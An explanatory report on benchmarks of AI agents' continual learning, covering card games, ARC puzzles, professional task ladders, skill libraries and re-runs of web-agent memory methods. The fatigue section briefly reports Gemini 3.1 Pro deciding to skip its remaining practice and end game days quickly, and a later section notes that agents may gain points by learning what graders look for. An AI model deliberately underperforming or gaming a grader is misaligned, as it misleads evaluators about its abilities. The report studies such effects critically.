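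The agents did not visibly improve. Over 30 playthroughs, the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly level and far below the 20 objectives that an experienced human player had achieved. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 from their first playthroughs, which reflected greater initial ability at the game rather than an improved ability to learn it.

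These first results were imprecise because the human baseline came from one player's account of a recent playthrough and Epoch AI ran each model only one to three times. A small upward trend could have gone unnoticed, but the agents clearly fell far short of the expert.

### Fatigue and the choice of deck

Epoch AI also measured how the agents played, which gives rare evidence about their tactics and exploration. In this game, damage takes the form of "fatigue", which moves cards from the top of the player's deck to a separate pile. The day ends when the deck runs out, so a player who takes less fatigue gets more rounds to pursue objectives.

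| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The numbers of rounds are consistent with a 24-card deck losing one card a round in addition to those lost to fatigue. The agents therefore had about half as much time as the expert. Epoch AI found that the agents often pursued objectives recklessly instead of first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that caused fatigue. They did not improve at this with practice, although they saw the consequences in every playthrough.

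The fatigue figure comes from the state of the game, so an agent cannot improve it by writing more careful-sounding explanations. But the figure can still be misleading. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro had very low fatigue in playthroughs 21 to 24 because it had decided to skip the rest of its practice and ended each day as quickly as it could by means that caused no fatigue.

The other measure concerns strategy. Before each playthrough the player builds a deck, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Epoch AI sorted the possible decks into 32 types, based on four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles. During practice, every model it charted used its favourite type at least half the time, and at least one never used any other type. An agent that keeps playing the same kind of deck can't find out whether another kind would work better.

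Trying more decks did not always lead to a higher score, however. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8, yet Opus 4.1 scored lower. To benefit from trying many decks, an agent also has to work out whether differences in score came from the deck, luck or poor tactics.

### Playing with a strategy guide

An agent may fail to improve because it cannot write useful notes or because it cannot use them. To separate these causes, Epoch AI gave agents a guide containing all the tactical and strategic advice that one experienced player could think of. Agents with the guide achieved 2 to 3.5 more objectives than agents that played ten times without it. Epoch AI considered this a modest effect for what was essentially an answer key, and suggested that the agents had trouble applying good advice.

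Epoch AI later replaced the guide with a more detailed one that recommended a particular deck and gave explicit steps, and the improvement was larger. The weaker original result was therefore partly due to the guide. But following a list of steps is easier than applying general advice to a changing game, so the new result does not show that agents could have made good use of the notes an ordinary player would write.

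Scores also depended on when the harness summarised the agent's context. An agent's notes are its only means of keeping specific details when this happens. Epoch AI's regularly updated benchmark page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when its context was summarised at 250,000 tokens than when it was summarised near the model's limit. That is nearly three objectives, about as much as the original guide added. Claude Fable 5, however, scored 11.9 points lower at the 250,000-token setting.

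### From no learning to some

On 27 July, Epoch AI introduced a "learning score" that compares practised agents with unpractised ones. One agent plays a game ten times, and its result is the better of its last two playthroughs. Another agent plays only twice, is told that it must score well immediately, and also keeps its better result. The learning score is the difference between the two results, so if the practised agent reaches 11 objectives and the other reaches 8, the score is 3. Because both agents keep the better of two playthroughs, the practised agent has no extra chance of a lucky result.

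This is close to the gain over a copy with memory turned off, though the agent that plays only twice may still take notes. Generality Labs, an auditor hired by Epoch AI, suggested runs without notes or summaries. Epoch AI judged that impractical because agents fill their context several times in a single playthrough. The auditors also found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes, which may be one reason practice did not help.

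The July headline that AI does not get better at this game with practice is out of date. At the time of the July audit, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. In mid-August, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still described little or no improvement with practice. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives from the longer run in one experimental setting, and other frontier models had gained 2 to 3.

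The new gains are still uncertain. Epoch AI had cut its larger experiments from ten runs to five, and the highest of several noisy results will usually overstate the true effect. It is also unclear how long the improvement would continue. Epoch AI stopped running 18-playthrough tests in September because the extra practice had made little difference. In addition, the learning score measures task success rather than reasoning.

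Epoch AI also had people play under similar conditions. Of the 15 it recruited, 13 stayed in the study, and the best player achieved all 21 objectives. The human learning scores compare each person's final two playthroughs with their first two, because people can't start again without their earlier experience. The early playthroughs did not count towards the final score, so people may have put less effort into them, although Epoch AI saw no sign of this in the records. Human and AI learning scores are therefore not directly comparable.

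### Astra's perfect scores

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised scores far more than any earlier model. It reached a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to a 7 October update summarised on the Epoch AI staff page of *Benjamin Ou*, one of the benchmark's creators. The card lets a player bypass much of the game's difficulty, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Earlier models had used it without realising its potential, and the best human player had also exploited it.

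Epoch AI accepts that this was a legitimate way to play but has banned the card, because it wants to measure more than whether a model can find "one weird trick". Several other strong models scored about the same with and without the card, so their older results are probably still fair. Astra's leaderboard score now comes from runs under the ban.

The perfect scores do not show whether Astra improved with practice or played well from the start, because a leaderboard score covers only the last two playthroughs. Since September, Epoch AI has analysed the full learning trajectories internally instead of publishing them as charts. It says that other frontier models gained 2 to 3 objectives but does not name the models.

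Suppose Astra noticed the card's power while reading the card database before its first playthrough. It would score highly from the start, and so would a copy with no stored experience. The reasoning would be impressive, but the ability would have come from OpenAI's training, not from practice. If Astra instead discovered the trick in its fifth playthrough, wrote it down and used it from then on, the resulting rise in its scores would count as learning. But most of the reasoning would have happened in the fifth playthrough. In the sixth, Astra would only need to remember which card to play, and it might be no better at finding such tricks in another game.

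### Slay the Spire

Epoch AI has since published SpireClimb, a benchmark based on the card game *Slay the Spire* and its sequel. According to Epoch AI's summary of 14 October, frontier models could barely beat *Slay the Spire* some months earlier, but now win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. This is rapid progress between generations of models, but measuring a learning curve would require following one model over many games.

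A separate project, AgenticSTS, comes closer to such a test. According to The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2*, its harness builds a new prompt for each decision from separate stores, including summaries of earlier games and a library of tactical skills, rather than giving the agent a growing log of its past moves. At the lowest difficulty, the agent won 3 of 10 games without these stores and 6 of 10 with the skill library. If the library made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur by chance more than a third of the time.

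The library worked equally well whether people had written the skills or the researchers had generated them from templates, so the comparison mainly tests whether skills help, not whether the agent can learn them. The effect of memory is more direct evidence about learning. The agent reached difficulty levels 6 to 8 when it kept its memory between games, and levels 2 to 4 when it did not. Harder levels require more than repeating a sequence of moves that worked before, but knowledge of particular cards and enemies could explain much of the difference.

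### Smooth curves over twelve hours

*EdgeBench* (2026) reports much more optimistic results. ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the company behind TikTok, released the benchmark in July. It has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games, and an agent can work on each for at least 12 hours. The agent can test its work any number of times in its own workspace and can also submit it to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns scores or other feedback.

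Five models attempted every task three times. ByteDance Seed plotted the best score so far against time and averaged the curves across tasks. The averages closely followed a log-sigmoid, an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic time axis:

*S*(*t*) = *S*ₘₐₓ / (1 + (*t*ₘᵢ_d / *t*)^β).

Here *S*(*t*) is the score after time *t*, *S*_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches, *t*_mid is the time at which it reaches half that ceiling, and β sets how steeply it rises. With a ceiling of 60, a midpoint of one hour and β = 1, the score would be 30 after one hour, 40 after two and 48 after four. Progress slows similarly in the real data. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve, reaching about three quarters of its final score in the first sixth of the time.

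ByteDance Seed explains the shape by treating a task as a network of small achievements, such as passing a test or learning a fact. Each achievement makes its neighbours easier to reach. If *x* is the fraction achieved so far, then

d*x* / d(ln *t*) = β*x*(1 − *x*).

Growth is slow when *x* is small, because the agent has little to build on, and when *x* is close to 1, because little remains to be gained. The logarithm of time appears because the theory assumes that each increase in difficulty multiplies the amount an agent has to search. Going from one hour to two therefore counts as much as going from six to twelve. Solving the equation gives the log-sigmoid.

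The average fit across the five models was *R*² = 0.998, where 1 would be perfect. Such a high value is less impressive here because an average of best-so-far scores can only rise and is already very smooth. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. The data therefore support an S-shape much more strongly than they support this particular theory.

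A curve fitted to only the first 6.5 hours also predicted the remaining scores to within one point. This is a stricter test, but the later scores were easier to predict because they changed little. Opus 4.8 gained only 3.2 points between hours six and twelve.

Averaging also hides how agents make progress. If the score on each of 100 tasks jumps from 0 to 100 in a single breakthrough, and the breakthroughs happen at different times, the average will rise smoothly even though no agent improved gradually on any task. *EdgeBench*'s individual curves include long plateaus and sudden jumps, and the fit gets steadily worse as fewer tasks go into the average. A company could not use the average curve to predict when its agent will solve a particular problem.

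One of the runs is more informative about reasoning. GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct a published analysis of gravitational waves from detector data, and its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 12 hours. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. When direct repairs stopped making progress, the agent split the mismatch in the signal into smaller problems and searched for a solution to each. Later it concentrated on the part of the analysis the judge had identified as weakest, which produced the run's largest increase in score.

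This looks like competent diagnosis, and the agent based its changes of direction on the evidence. But the judge gave separate scores for each part of the work, so the agent did not have to find the weak point alone. This is also a single case, and GPT-5.5 may have been just as good at diagnosis when the run began.

### Newer models that improve faster

*EdgeBench* also claims that learning speed doubles about every three months. To limit the effect of prior knowledge, ByteDance Seed chose 18 tasks on which models released since September 2025 had similar first-attempt scores, averaging about 7 points out of 100. It defined learning speed as the points gained in the next two hours. By this measure, GPT-5.5 in April 2026 learned about eight times as fast as GPT-5-Codex had 221 days earlier.

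Newer models also turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements, so their gains did not come only from trying more often. But later gains may not come from learning, even when models' first attempts are similar. A more capable model may write better code in the second hour without having learned anything from the first, particularly when a task is too long to finish in one attempt. The trend also compares different models, so it does not mean that any one agent learns faster as it gains experience. The gain cannot keep doubling for long, because it is measured on a 100-point scale.

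### One long run and many sessions

ByteDance Seed tested whether agents were merely benefiting from more attempts. On 17 tasks, it compared one continuous 12-hour run of Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour attempts. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the separate attempts 36.1, so continuity added 6.9 points for the same total time.

That advantage combines the effects of keeping what the agent had learned and keeping its unfinished work. In a continuous run, an agent building a large program can carry on from its latest version, while each separate attempt has to start from nothing. To separate the two effects, a third group could restart every two hours with the latest files but no record of how they were made. If this group also scored about 43, the advantage would come from saved work.

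On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored higher with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000, by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 points after twelve. With either window, it could keep files and notes. Some of what helps an agent during a long run is therefore in its context, which the harness clears when a session ends.

EBR-bench resembles work over many sessions more closely than *EdgeBench* does, even though its playthroughs belong to one long run. Each playthrough restarts the game, so the agent keeps only what it has learned, and it has to preserve the details in notes because its context is repeatedly summarised. In *EdgeBench*, the agent keeps improving the same piece of work with frequent guidance from a judge. After twelve hours it has a better program or proof, but nobody has tested whether it would be better prepared for the next task.

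## Tests on related but unseen tasks

A stored answer is useless if the task has changed since the agent stored it. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 therefore change the tasks to test for something more general than recall. Some repeat a familiar kind of problem with new data, while others give new assignments that share steps, files or conventions with old ones. The hardest tests use problems whose rules the agent has never seen, and these come closest to testing reasoning. All the benchmarks score completed work or the resources used to complete it, so their evidence about reasoning is indirect.

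### Familiar puzzles with new inputs

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) builds a task stream from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019 to test how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one grid of coloured cells into another. One rule, for example, lays out a grid and its three rotations as four quadrants. The puzzles require basic notions such as objects and counting but no specialised knowledge, so an agent can't improve by learning facts about a company or a database.

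The stream consists of 200 visits to 25 puzzles, eight to each, and every visit is a new session. A program generates a new input grid for every visit, so no earlier output is correct on a later one. Each puzzle comes up in short bursts separated by visits to other puzzles, and the longest gap is 141 visits.

On each visit the agent sees an identifier for the puzzle and one input grid. It can submit an output grid, and is told only whether the grid is right. It can also request a demonstration, which is another input grid with its correct output. Each wrong submission and each demonstration uses 1 point of a 16-point budget, with a limit of eight of each. A visit that ends without a solution counts as using all 16 points, however few demonstrations the agent requested.

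Suppose an agent meets the rotation puzzle for the first time. It requests three demonstrations, submits a wrong grid and then submits the right one, which costs 4 points or 25% of the budget. When the puzzle returns with a new grid, the cost might depend on what the agent kept as follows:

| What the agent kept | Demonstrations | Wrong answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| The three demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 1 |
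| The rule in words, with a reminder to check it against a demonstration | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A working program for the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lenton and colleagues compare each agent with a memory-off copy on the same visits. If the copy uses a share *U*₀ of its budget and the agent uses *U*, the share saved is

*S* = (*U*₀ − *U*) / *U*₀.

In the example, an agent that keeps only the demonstrations saves (4 − 1)/4, or 75%, even though it has to work out the rule again. The benchmark therefore includes a simple baseline that stores every demonstration it buys and replays it for free on later visits. An agent has to beat this baseline to show that it kept anything more useful than the demonstrations.

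After the stream, Lenton and colleagues froze each agent's memory and tested the agent on four new grids for each of the 25 puzzles. They ran three harnesses, prime-agent, hermes-agent and openclaw, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. In every session, they told the agents that puzzles would return with new grids and that they would lose points for errors and demonstrations. When the agents chose what to keep, none of the three saved a measurable share of the budget.

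The researchers then added a message after every visit asking the agent to store anything that might help with the same puzzle later. With this message, prime-agent saved 42%, while hermes-agent and openclaw saved 18% and 7%, both within the noise. In a third condition, the researchers instructed the agent to write a Python program for each puzzle, check it against the demonstrations, store it, and run it when the puzzle came up again. All three harnesses then saved between 62% and 72%.

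The last result shows that the model could write usable programs and that the harnesses could carry them between sessions. But Lenton and colleagues had already worked out what a good memory for this job looks like, so the agents had less to learn. Running a stored program on a new grid also takes almost no inference. Testing on new inputs prevents agents from succeeding by recalling old answers, but they can still succeed by reusing a remembered procedure.

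### Why most stored advice saved nothing

Each harness failed for a different reason. In prime-agent, a note disappears at the end of the session unless the agent marks it as global. The harness's prompt explained this, but GPT-6 Luna marked no notes as global in 600 sessions. In openclaw, a scheduled process promotes memories to a file that every session loads, but only after the agent has searched for them several times. The process never promoted any. When the researchers asked openclaw to save notes, it wrote dozens, many named after particular puzzles, and then almost never opened the right one.

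Hermes-agent loaded a stored skill on practically every return visit, but the skills mostly held general advice about method. Such advice could improve every visit a little, but it doesn't contain the rule of the specific puzzle. It may also have displaced better habits. At the model's low reasoning setting, the agent with stored skills ran code 2.7 times per visit, compared with 15.4 times for its copy with memory turned off.

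At that setting, hermes-agent also kept some files about individual puzzles, and on 46 return visits the model received text naming the current puzzle. It solved the puzzle on 52% of those visits, compared with 81% of the others. The files did not necessarily cause the lower rate, because the process that writes them runs only after long stretches of tool use, so they may have concerned the harder puzzles.

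In a run of prime-agent, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 Flash used less of its budget on average when the harness showed it a relevant rule. GLM wrote down a rule in words for each of the 25 puzzles and marked these notes as global, but the harness displayed only six notes at the start of a session and selected them before revealing the puzzle. On 154 return visits to puzzles with a stored note, it displayed a relevant one 40 times. GLM solved the puzzle on all 40 of those visits and used 10.6% of the budget on average. On the other 114 it used 23.7%, close to the 24.7% that a copy of the model with memory turned off used on return visits. The harness didn't choose the 40 visits at random, so the puzzles may explain part of the difference. Over three complete runs, GLM's own notes saved 25% on familiar puzzles, about half as much as storing the demonstrations did.

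Some of these failures could have come from the researchers' set-up, because several of prime-agent's bundled skills did not load and openclaw's memory search could not reach the service it needed. Lenton and colleagues installed the missing skills and reran two open-weight models, but the results changed no more than chance would explain. They also ran a shorter test of openclaw with search enabled and found no improvement. Their employer, Unify, builds agent systems, but none of the three in the study.

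These results therefore provide little evidence about how well the agents reasoned. Most of the potential savings were lost because the agent stored the wrong information or the harness didn't deliver the right information, and a few paragraphs of instructions recovered most of them.

### Streams with planned connections

Stored experience has an obvious use whenever a puzzle returns in *Continual-ARC*'s stream, but in many other streams nobody knows whether later tasks could benefit from earlier ones. Suppose one agent stores tested, reusable code and another stores rambling summaries. If only 2 of the next 100 tasks have anything in common with past work, even the better memory can add at most 2 points. Normal variation would hide a gain that small, so both designs would appear equally useless.

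*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) controls how tasks relate. In its compositional streams, later tasks are designed so that the agent can reuse partial solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones. It compares these with naive streams, which don't guarantee that anything can be reused. In programming, for instance, an early task might ask for a function that reads dates in several formats, and a later one for a booking system that needs such a function. Because the designer knows which piece the later task needs, they can more easily tell whether the agent failed to store, retrieve or use it.

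The benchmark covers programming, research and language reasoning. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* describes how it measures three kinds of gain. Plasticity is the gain during the agent's first pass through the task stream, while it is still adding to its memory. Stability is what the agent can still do when the evaluator freezes the memory and repeats the tasks. Generalization is the gain on held-out tasks, similar to forward transfer.

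A memory design can do well on repeated tasks and badly on held-out ones. For instance, saved answers should help when the same tasks return but do little for tasks the agent hasn't seen.

Yan and colleagues found near-zero gains when agents worked through six unrelated benchmarks, and controlled streams would help explain why. Those agents may have had poor memories, or their tasks may have offered little to reuse. If the same agents gained substantially on a compositional stream, the second explanation would be more likely. But a stream designed for reuse will exaggerate the value of memory for a company whose tasks seldom build on one another, so the naive stream may be a better guide for that company.

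An agent can also reuse earlier experience in different ways within a task. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) gives agents a series of machine-learning research problems and measures how earlier experience changes their starting point, exploration and final result. An agent that begins a new project with the best model from the last one has a better starting point. If it also runs more informative experiments from there, it may have become better at research. The final result alone does not show whether an agent benefited from a better starting point or from better research.

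### Ladders of professional work

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) applies the idea of connected tasks to ordinary jobs. Its 120 tasks, written by more than 50 professionals, cover 89 roles in fields such as finance, law, healthcare and media. Each task is a sequence of five assignments in the same role and setting, and the agent must pass one assignment to unlock the next. Later assignments can draw on the files and data, ways of using tools, successful strategies, user preferences and professional conventions from earlier ones. An evaluation agent checks each submission against human-written criteria.

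The evaluation covered 17 combinations of harness and model. The models' weights were frozen, but the agents could keep notes and skills from one level to the next and from one ladder to the next. In the first trial, agents could make one submission per level. In the second, an agent that failed received detailed feedback and could revise and resubmit its work once. The second trial raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. Even with feedback, the best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed only 47.7% of the 600 levels and finished 23.3% of the ladders.

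The 5.3-point rise is mainly evidence about how well agents correct their own work after feedback. An agent that fixes a budget report after learning which totals were wrong has used the feedback well, but it may not do better on the next report. A second attempt would also sometimes succeed without feedback.

The ladder magnifies such improvements, because each extra pass unlocks further levels. Suppose an agent has the same probability *p* of passing every level it reaches. The expected share of all levels it clears is

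(*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + *p*⁴ + *p*⁵) / 5.

If *p* rises from 0.72 to 0.76, this share rises from about 41% to 47%, so a 4-point improvement on each assignment becomes a 6-point improvement in the overall score.

The same formula shows why scores on a ladder don't separate learning from prior competence. An agent with *p* = 0.76 that learned nothing between levels would clear about 47% of the levels and complete *p*⁵, or 25%, of the ladders. Both figures are close to Opus 5's results, which are therefore compatible with no learning between levels. They are equally compatible with a lot of learning, if the later levels are harder and experience made up for the added difficulty. A more capable model would also clear more levels without learning anything between them.

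The benchmark lets evaluators separate these possibilities because they can start a ladder at any level and supply the files that level requires. They could compare an agent that has climbed to level 4 with a fresh copy that starts there with the same files. Any advantage for the first agent would come from what it learned on the way up, though that could still be a user's preferences rather than a better way of working. The comparison would need to include ladders on which the agent would normally have failed early, or it would cover only tasks that suited the agent from the start.

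### Skills compared with a plain history

Many harnesses turn experience into skills on the assumption that a written procedure will transfer better than a record of past work. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. The tasks in each field progress from easy to hard and are ordered so that agents can reuse skills. By one estimate, about 70% of tasks need at least one core skill that has come up before. After each task, the agent received the evaluator's feedback and could write or revise its skills.

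Guan and colleagues compared this agent with a memory-off copy. Across three models and five fields, stored experience raised the average score by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1, with improvements in 13 of 15 combinations. This comparison does not isolate the skills, because the learning agent also kept its earlier work and the evaluator's feedback in context. So the researchers added a third condition, in which the agent kept its history and feedback but could not write skills. They ran all three conditions with GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in law, finance and healthcare:

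| What the agent kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.469 |
| History and feedback | 0.585 |
| History, feedback and skills | 0.582 |

These averages cover tasks on which every condition produced a valid output. Writing down skills added nothing overall to what the agents gained from their history. This agrees with Asawa and colleagues' findings in Continual Learning Bench. The same caution applies about histories short enough to fit in the context window.

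The averages are equal, but the results differ by kind of task. Agents with skills did better in five of six comparisons on questions with one exact answer, and tied in the sixth. Agents with only their history did better in five of six comparisons on open-ended work that another model graded against a list of criteria. Guan and colleagues suggest that skills help an agent follow a fixed procedure or format but can tie it too closely to earlier solutions when a task needs a different one. *SkillLearnBench* (2026), which compares four methods of generating skills, similarly found that learned skills helped most on tasks with a clear, repeatable workflow and could lower performance on open-ended ones.

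The quality of a skill library also depended on the model. GPT-5.3-Codex built a fairly small library and used it often. GPT-4o, a much older model, wrote more skills but used them less, because many were too specific to a single task. The number of skills an agent saves is therefore a poor measure of how much it has learned.

Some of the gains may come from the agent learning how it is graded. On healthcare questions with exact answers, GPT-5.3-Codex rose from 32% to 86%, whether or not it wrote skills. Exact matching rejects a correct answer in the wrong form, so the agent could have gained many of these points by learning how to format its answers. That explanation fits the open-ended healthcare tasks less well. The agent's score on those rose from 0.40 to 0.60 with history alone, and it depends on the content of the advice as well as its form. Even so, an agent can also learn from feedback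 what a grader tends to look for in the content.

Mathematics had the smallest average gain, 0.052, and is the field where remembered facts and formats should help least. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse there with stored experience than without it. The tasks ranged from algebra to research-level problems, so there was plenty of room for a general improvement in reasoning to raise the score.

### Puzzles with new rules

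A more demanding test uses problems that require a different rule from any the agent has seen. *ArcMemo* (2025), an early attempt with ARC-AGI-1, extracted abstract concepts from solved puzzles and gave them to the model when it worked on others. For example, a memory might record that a rule can move an object to a corner, rather than that a blue square moved to the top-left corner of one grid. The more abstract version could help with puzzles of other colours and shapes. With this kind of memory, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 55.17% to 59.33%.

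The gain is modest, about four puzzles in a hundred. The memory also started with 160 human-written solutions, so the result is better evidence that good concepts help than that an agent can learn from its own work. Repeating the experiment on ARC-AGI-1 with current models would leave little room to measure a gain. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

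Lenton and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using smaller models and scoring the cost of each solution. After the stream, they tested their agents on 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles whose rules had not appeared in the stream. The puzzles are public and may have been in the models' training data, but that would help the copies with memory turned off just as much.

Most of these tests used two open-weight models. GLM-5.3 Flash is the stronger one, and Qwen3.5-9B is a small model that often failed to operate the harness. In some runs, GLM acted as Qwen's teacher.

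| Agent | Saved on familiar puzzles | Saved on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM, choosing what to keep (three runs) | 25% | 8% |
| GLM, with instructions to keep a program per puzzle | 74% | 7%, within noise |
| Qwen, choosing what to keep | −1%, within noise | −1%, within noise |
| Qwen, with all of GLM's saved files in its prompt | 64% | 2%, within noise |
| Qwen, with weights trained to imitate GLM | 57% | 29% |

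Stored programs helped greatly on familiar puzzles but made no measurable difference on new ones. The three harnesses with GPT-6 Luna showed the same pattern. For example, a program that rotates a grid into four quadrants doesn't directly help with a puzzle whose rule is to fill in enclosed shapes.

GLM's own notes are a partial exception. Lenton and colleagues needed dozens of repeated tests to measure the 8% saving, which is roughly one fewer demonstration or wrong answer for every three or four puzzles. The saving could come from slightly better reasoning or from a better sense of when another demonstration is worth requesting.

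Programs could in principle help with new puzzles if the agent broke the programs into reusable parts. The stream's puzzle generators build all their rules from 160 basic functions, such as filling cells and shifting objects, and new puzzles need many of the same operations. Lenton and colleagues therefore told GLM to keep a library of small general functions and to build each puzzle's program from them.

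GLM followed the instructions only superficially. By the end, its library held 75 functions, and all 25 of its programs imported the library. But 21 of those programs each called a single function that contained the entire solution, and only one function was used by more than one program. The library produced no measurable savings on new puzzles.

The researchers then gave GLM the real building blocks, a set of 131 functions. This did not help either, because GLM used them on fewer than one visit in ten and otherwise wrote its programs from scratch. GLM could easily write those functions when it needed them, so it had little reason to look them up.

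The test may also miss some improvement in a model as strong as GLM. With its memory off, GLM already solved at least 94% of the new puzzles, and in the researchers' set-up for testing the building blocks, most of its remaining cost was for demonstrations. However well an agent reasons, it needs at least one example to know a new rule, so better reasoning would lower the cost only if the agent needed fewer examples or made fewer mistakes. The harder versions of the benchmark, which use ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, leave more room for improvement, but Lenton and colleagues report only early results for them.

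### Training on a teacher's moves

Only one method in *Continual-ARC* produced a large improvement on new puzzles, and it changed the model's weights. In this method, called DAgger, Qwen played through the stream, and the researchers prompted GLM for what it would have done at each point in Qwen's games. After each round, they trained a small set of extra weights on GLM's replies, so that Qwen would act more like GLM in the situations that came up in its own games. The training used about 21,000 replies, and the computing cost about $1,200.

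The trained model solved 47 to 52 of the 100 new puzzles in each test, compared with 13 to 26 for the untrained model in the same harness. Part of this gain came from learning to use the harness. Untrained Qwen often failed to write an action that the program could read. It solved more puzzles in a simple loop without a harness, about 31 to 34, but still clearly fewer than the trained model.

Another part of the improvement came from waiting for a demonstration before answering. Untrained Qwen submitted an answer before seeing any demonstration on 35% of visits, and the trained model never did. To test how much this mattered, Lenton and colleagues gave untrained Qwen the page of playing advice that GLM had read when it taught Qwen. Untrained Qwen then answered too early on only 5% of visits, but it still solved just 22 to 33 puzzles. Most of the improvement from training therefore came from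 something other than this waiting, plausibly better inference of the rules.

The comparison with stored files supports this reading. When the researchers put all 71 of GLM's stored files in Qwen's prompt, Qwen saved about as much as the trained model did on familiar puzzles, but almost nothing on new ones. GLM also wrote Qwen a letter with the advice it thought would help most on future puzzles, and this did not help with new ones either. GLM's notes helped Qwen with the 25 puzzles they covered without making it better at working out a new rule. This partly supports Patel's objection that much of a skill is never recorded in the notes, though a stronger model might have used the same notes better.

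However, Qwen learned this ability from a model that could already solve nearly all of the puzzles. Lenton and colleagues also tried to train Qwen on the outcomes of its own games, but progress stalled after a few early successes because it won too rarely to learn much. Another method, in which Qwen learned from a version of itself that could see the teacher's move, often made it worse. An agent that works alone can evidently save a procedure and apply it to new data of the same kind, but the large improvement on unfamiliar rules required a better reasoner to learn from. A company that had such a reasoner could also give it the work directly.

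## Whether reported gains survive re-running

Many published gains from stored experience are based on one to five runs. Agents that store experience can vary a good deal from run to run, so a small gain may disappear when someone repeats the experiment. In 2026 several research groups re-tested published methods with more runs, different task orders or fairer baselines. Most of the gains shrank, though the groups measured task success rather than reasoning.

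### Two web agents, run again

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) re-ran two methods that let an agent learn while it works through a stream of web tasks. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) summarises successful attempts as short procedures and puts all of these procedures in the prompt. ReasoningBank writes up to three general lessons after each task, successful or not, and later retrieves the most relevant.

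The Salesforce researchers used 812 tasks from WebArena (on sites such as a shop, a forum and a map), 910 from VisualWebArena (which also requires looking at images) and 267 from SCUBA (which uses customer-management software). They had GPT-5-mini perform the tasks and write the memories. They gave the model the true result of each task, so it did not have to judge its own success. They ran each setting three times.

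| Benchmark | Memory-off copy | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 54.8% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| VisualWebArena | 54.9% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| SCUBA | 29.7% | 28.0% | 31.1% |

The original gains on WebArena were larger. AWM had raised the score of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.7% to 36.3%, and ReasoningBank had raised that of an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 46.7% to 53.9% on 684 of the tasks. Ye and colleagues' agent scored 55.3% without memory on a subset of the same size. ReasoningBank's gain in the re-run was 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.23). With six runs, the gain was 1.4 points and still not significant (*p* = 0.07).

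Ye and colleagues conclude that these methods help less when the agent is already strong. Their additional tests suggest this is only part of the explanation. GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker model, scored 40.6% without ReasoningBank and 40.5% with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model in the original study, gained 2 points instead of 7. The original result may have been a lucky run, or the lessons may have made up for weaknesses in the original harness.

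### How one result affects later tasks

A failure on task 5 can affect how the agent approaches task 6 only if the agent has memory, because the lesson it writes after task 5 can then influence every later task.

One of the WebArena tasks asks whether a driver can get from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. In one run, the map site did not show a route. The agent took the coordinates from the page address, calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula, multiplied it by about 1.3 to allow for roads, and correctly answered yes. It then saved a lesson recommending this method whenever directions are unavailable. The method suits a yes-or-no question with a wide margin, but not a question about the exact length of a route. Ye and colleagues found that the earlier a run stored the haversine method, the more often the agent retrieved it later. One failure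 to show a route could therefore affect scores on many other tasks.

Tang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added lessons to an agent's memory one after another. Errors accumulated even though the lessons had improved results on the episodes they came from.

Results within a run are therefore not independent, which matters for the statistics. Suppose an agent attempts *n* tasks, each with a probability *p* of success, and the results of any two tasks have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the run's score is

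Var = *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

With 100 tasks, *p* = 0.5 and no correlation, the standard deviation is 5 points. A correlation of 0.05 raises it to about 12 points, and the 100 tasks provide as much information as 17 independent ones. Real correlations are probably smaller, since no group of tasks in Ye and colleagues' main experiments had a standard deviation above 4.3 points. But an evaluator who treats the tasks as independent will still understate the uncertainty, so the unit of analysis should be the whole run through the stream.

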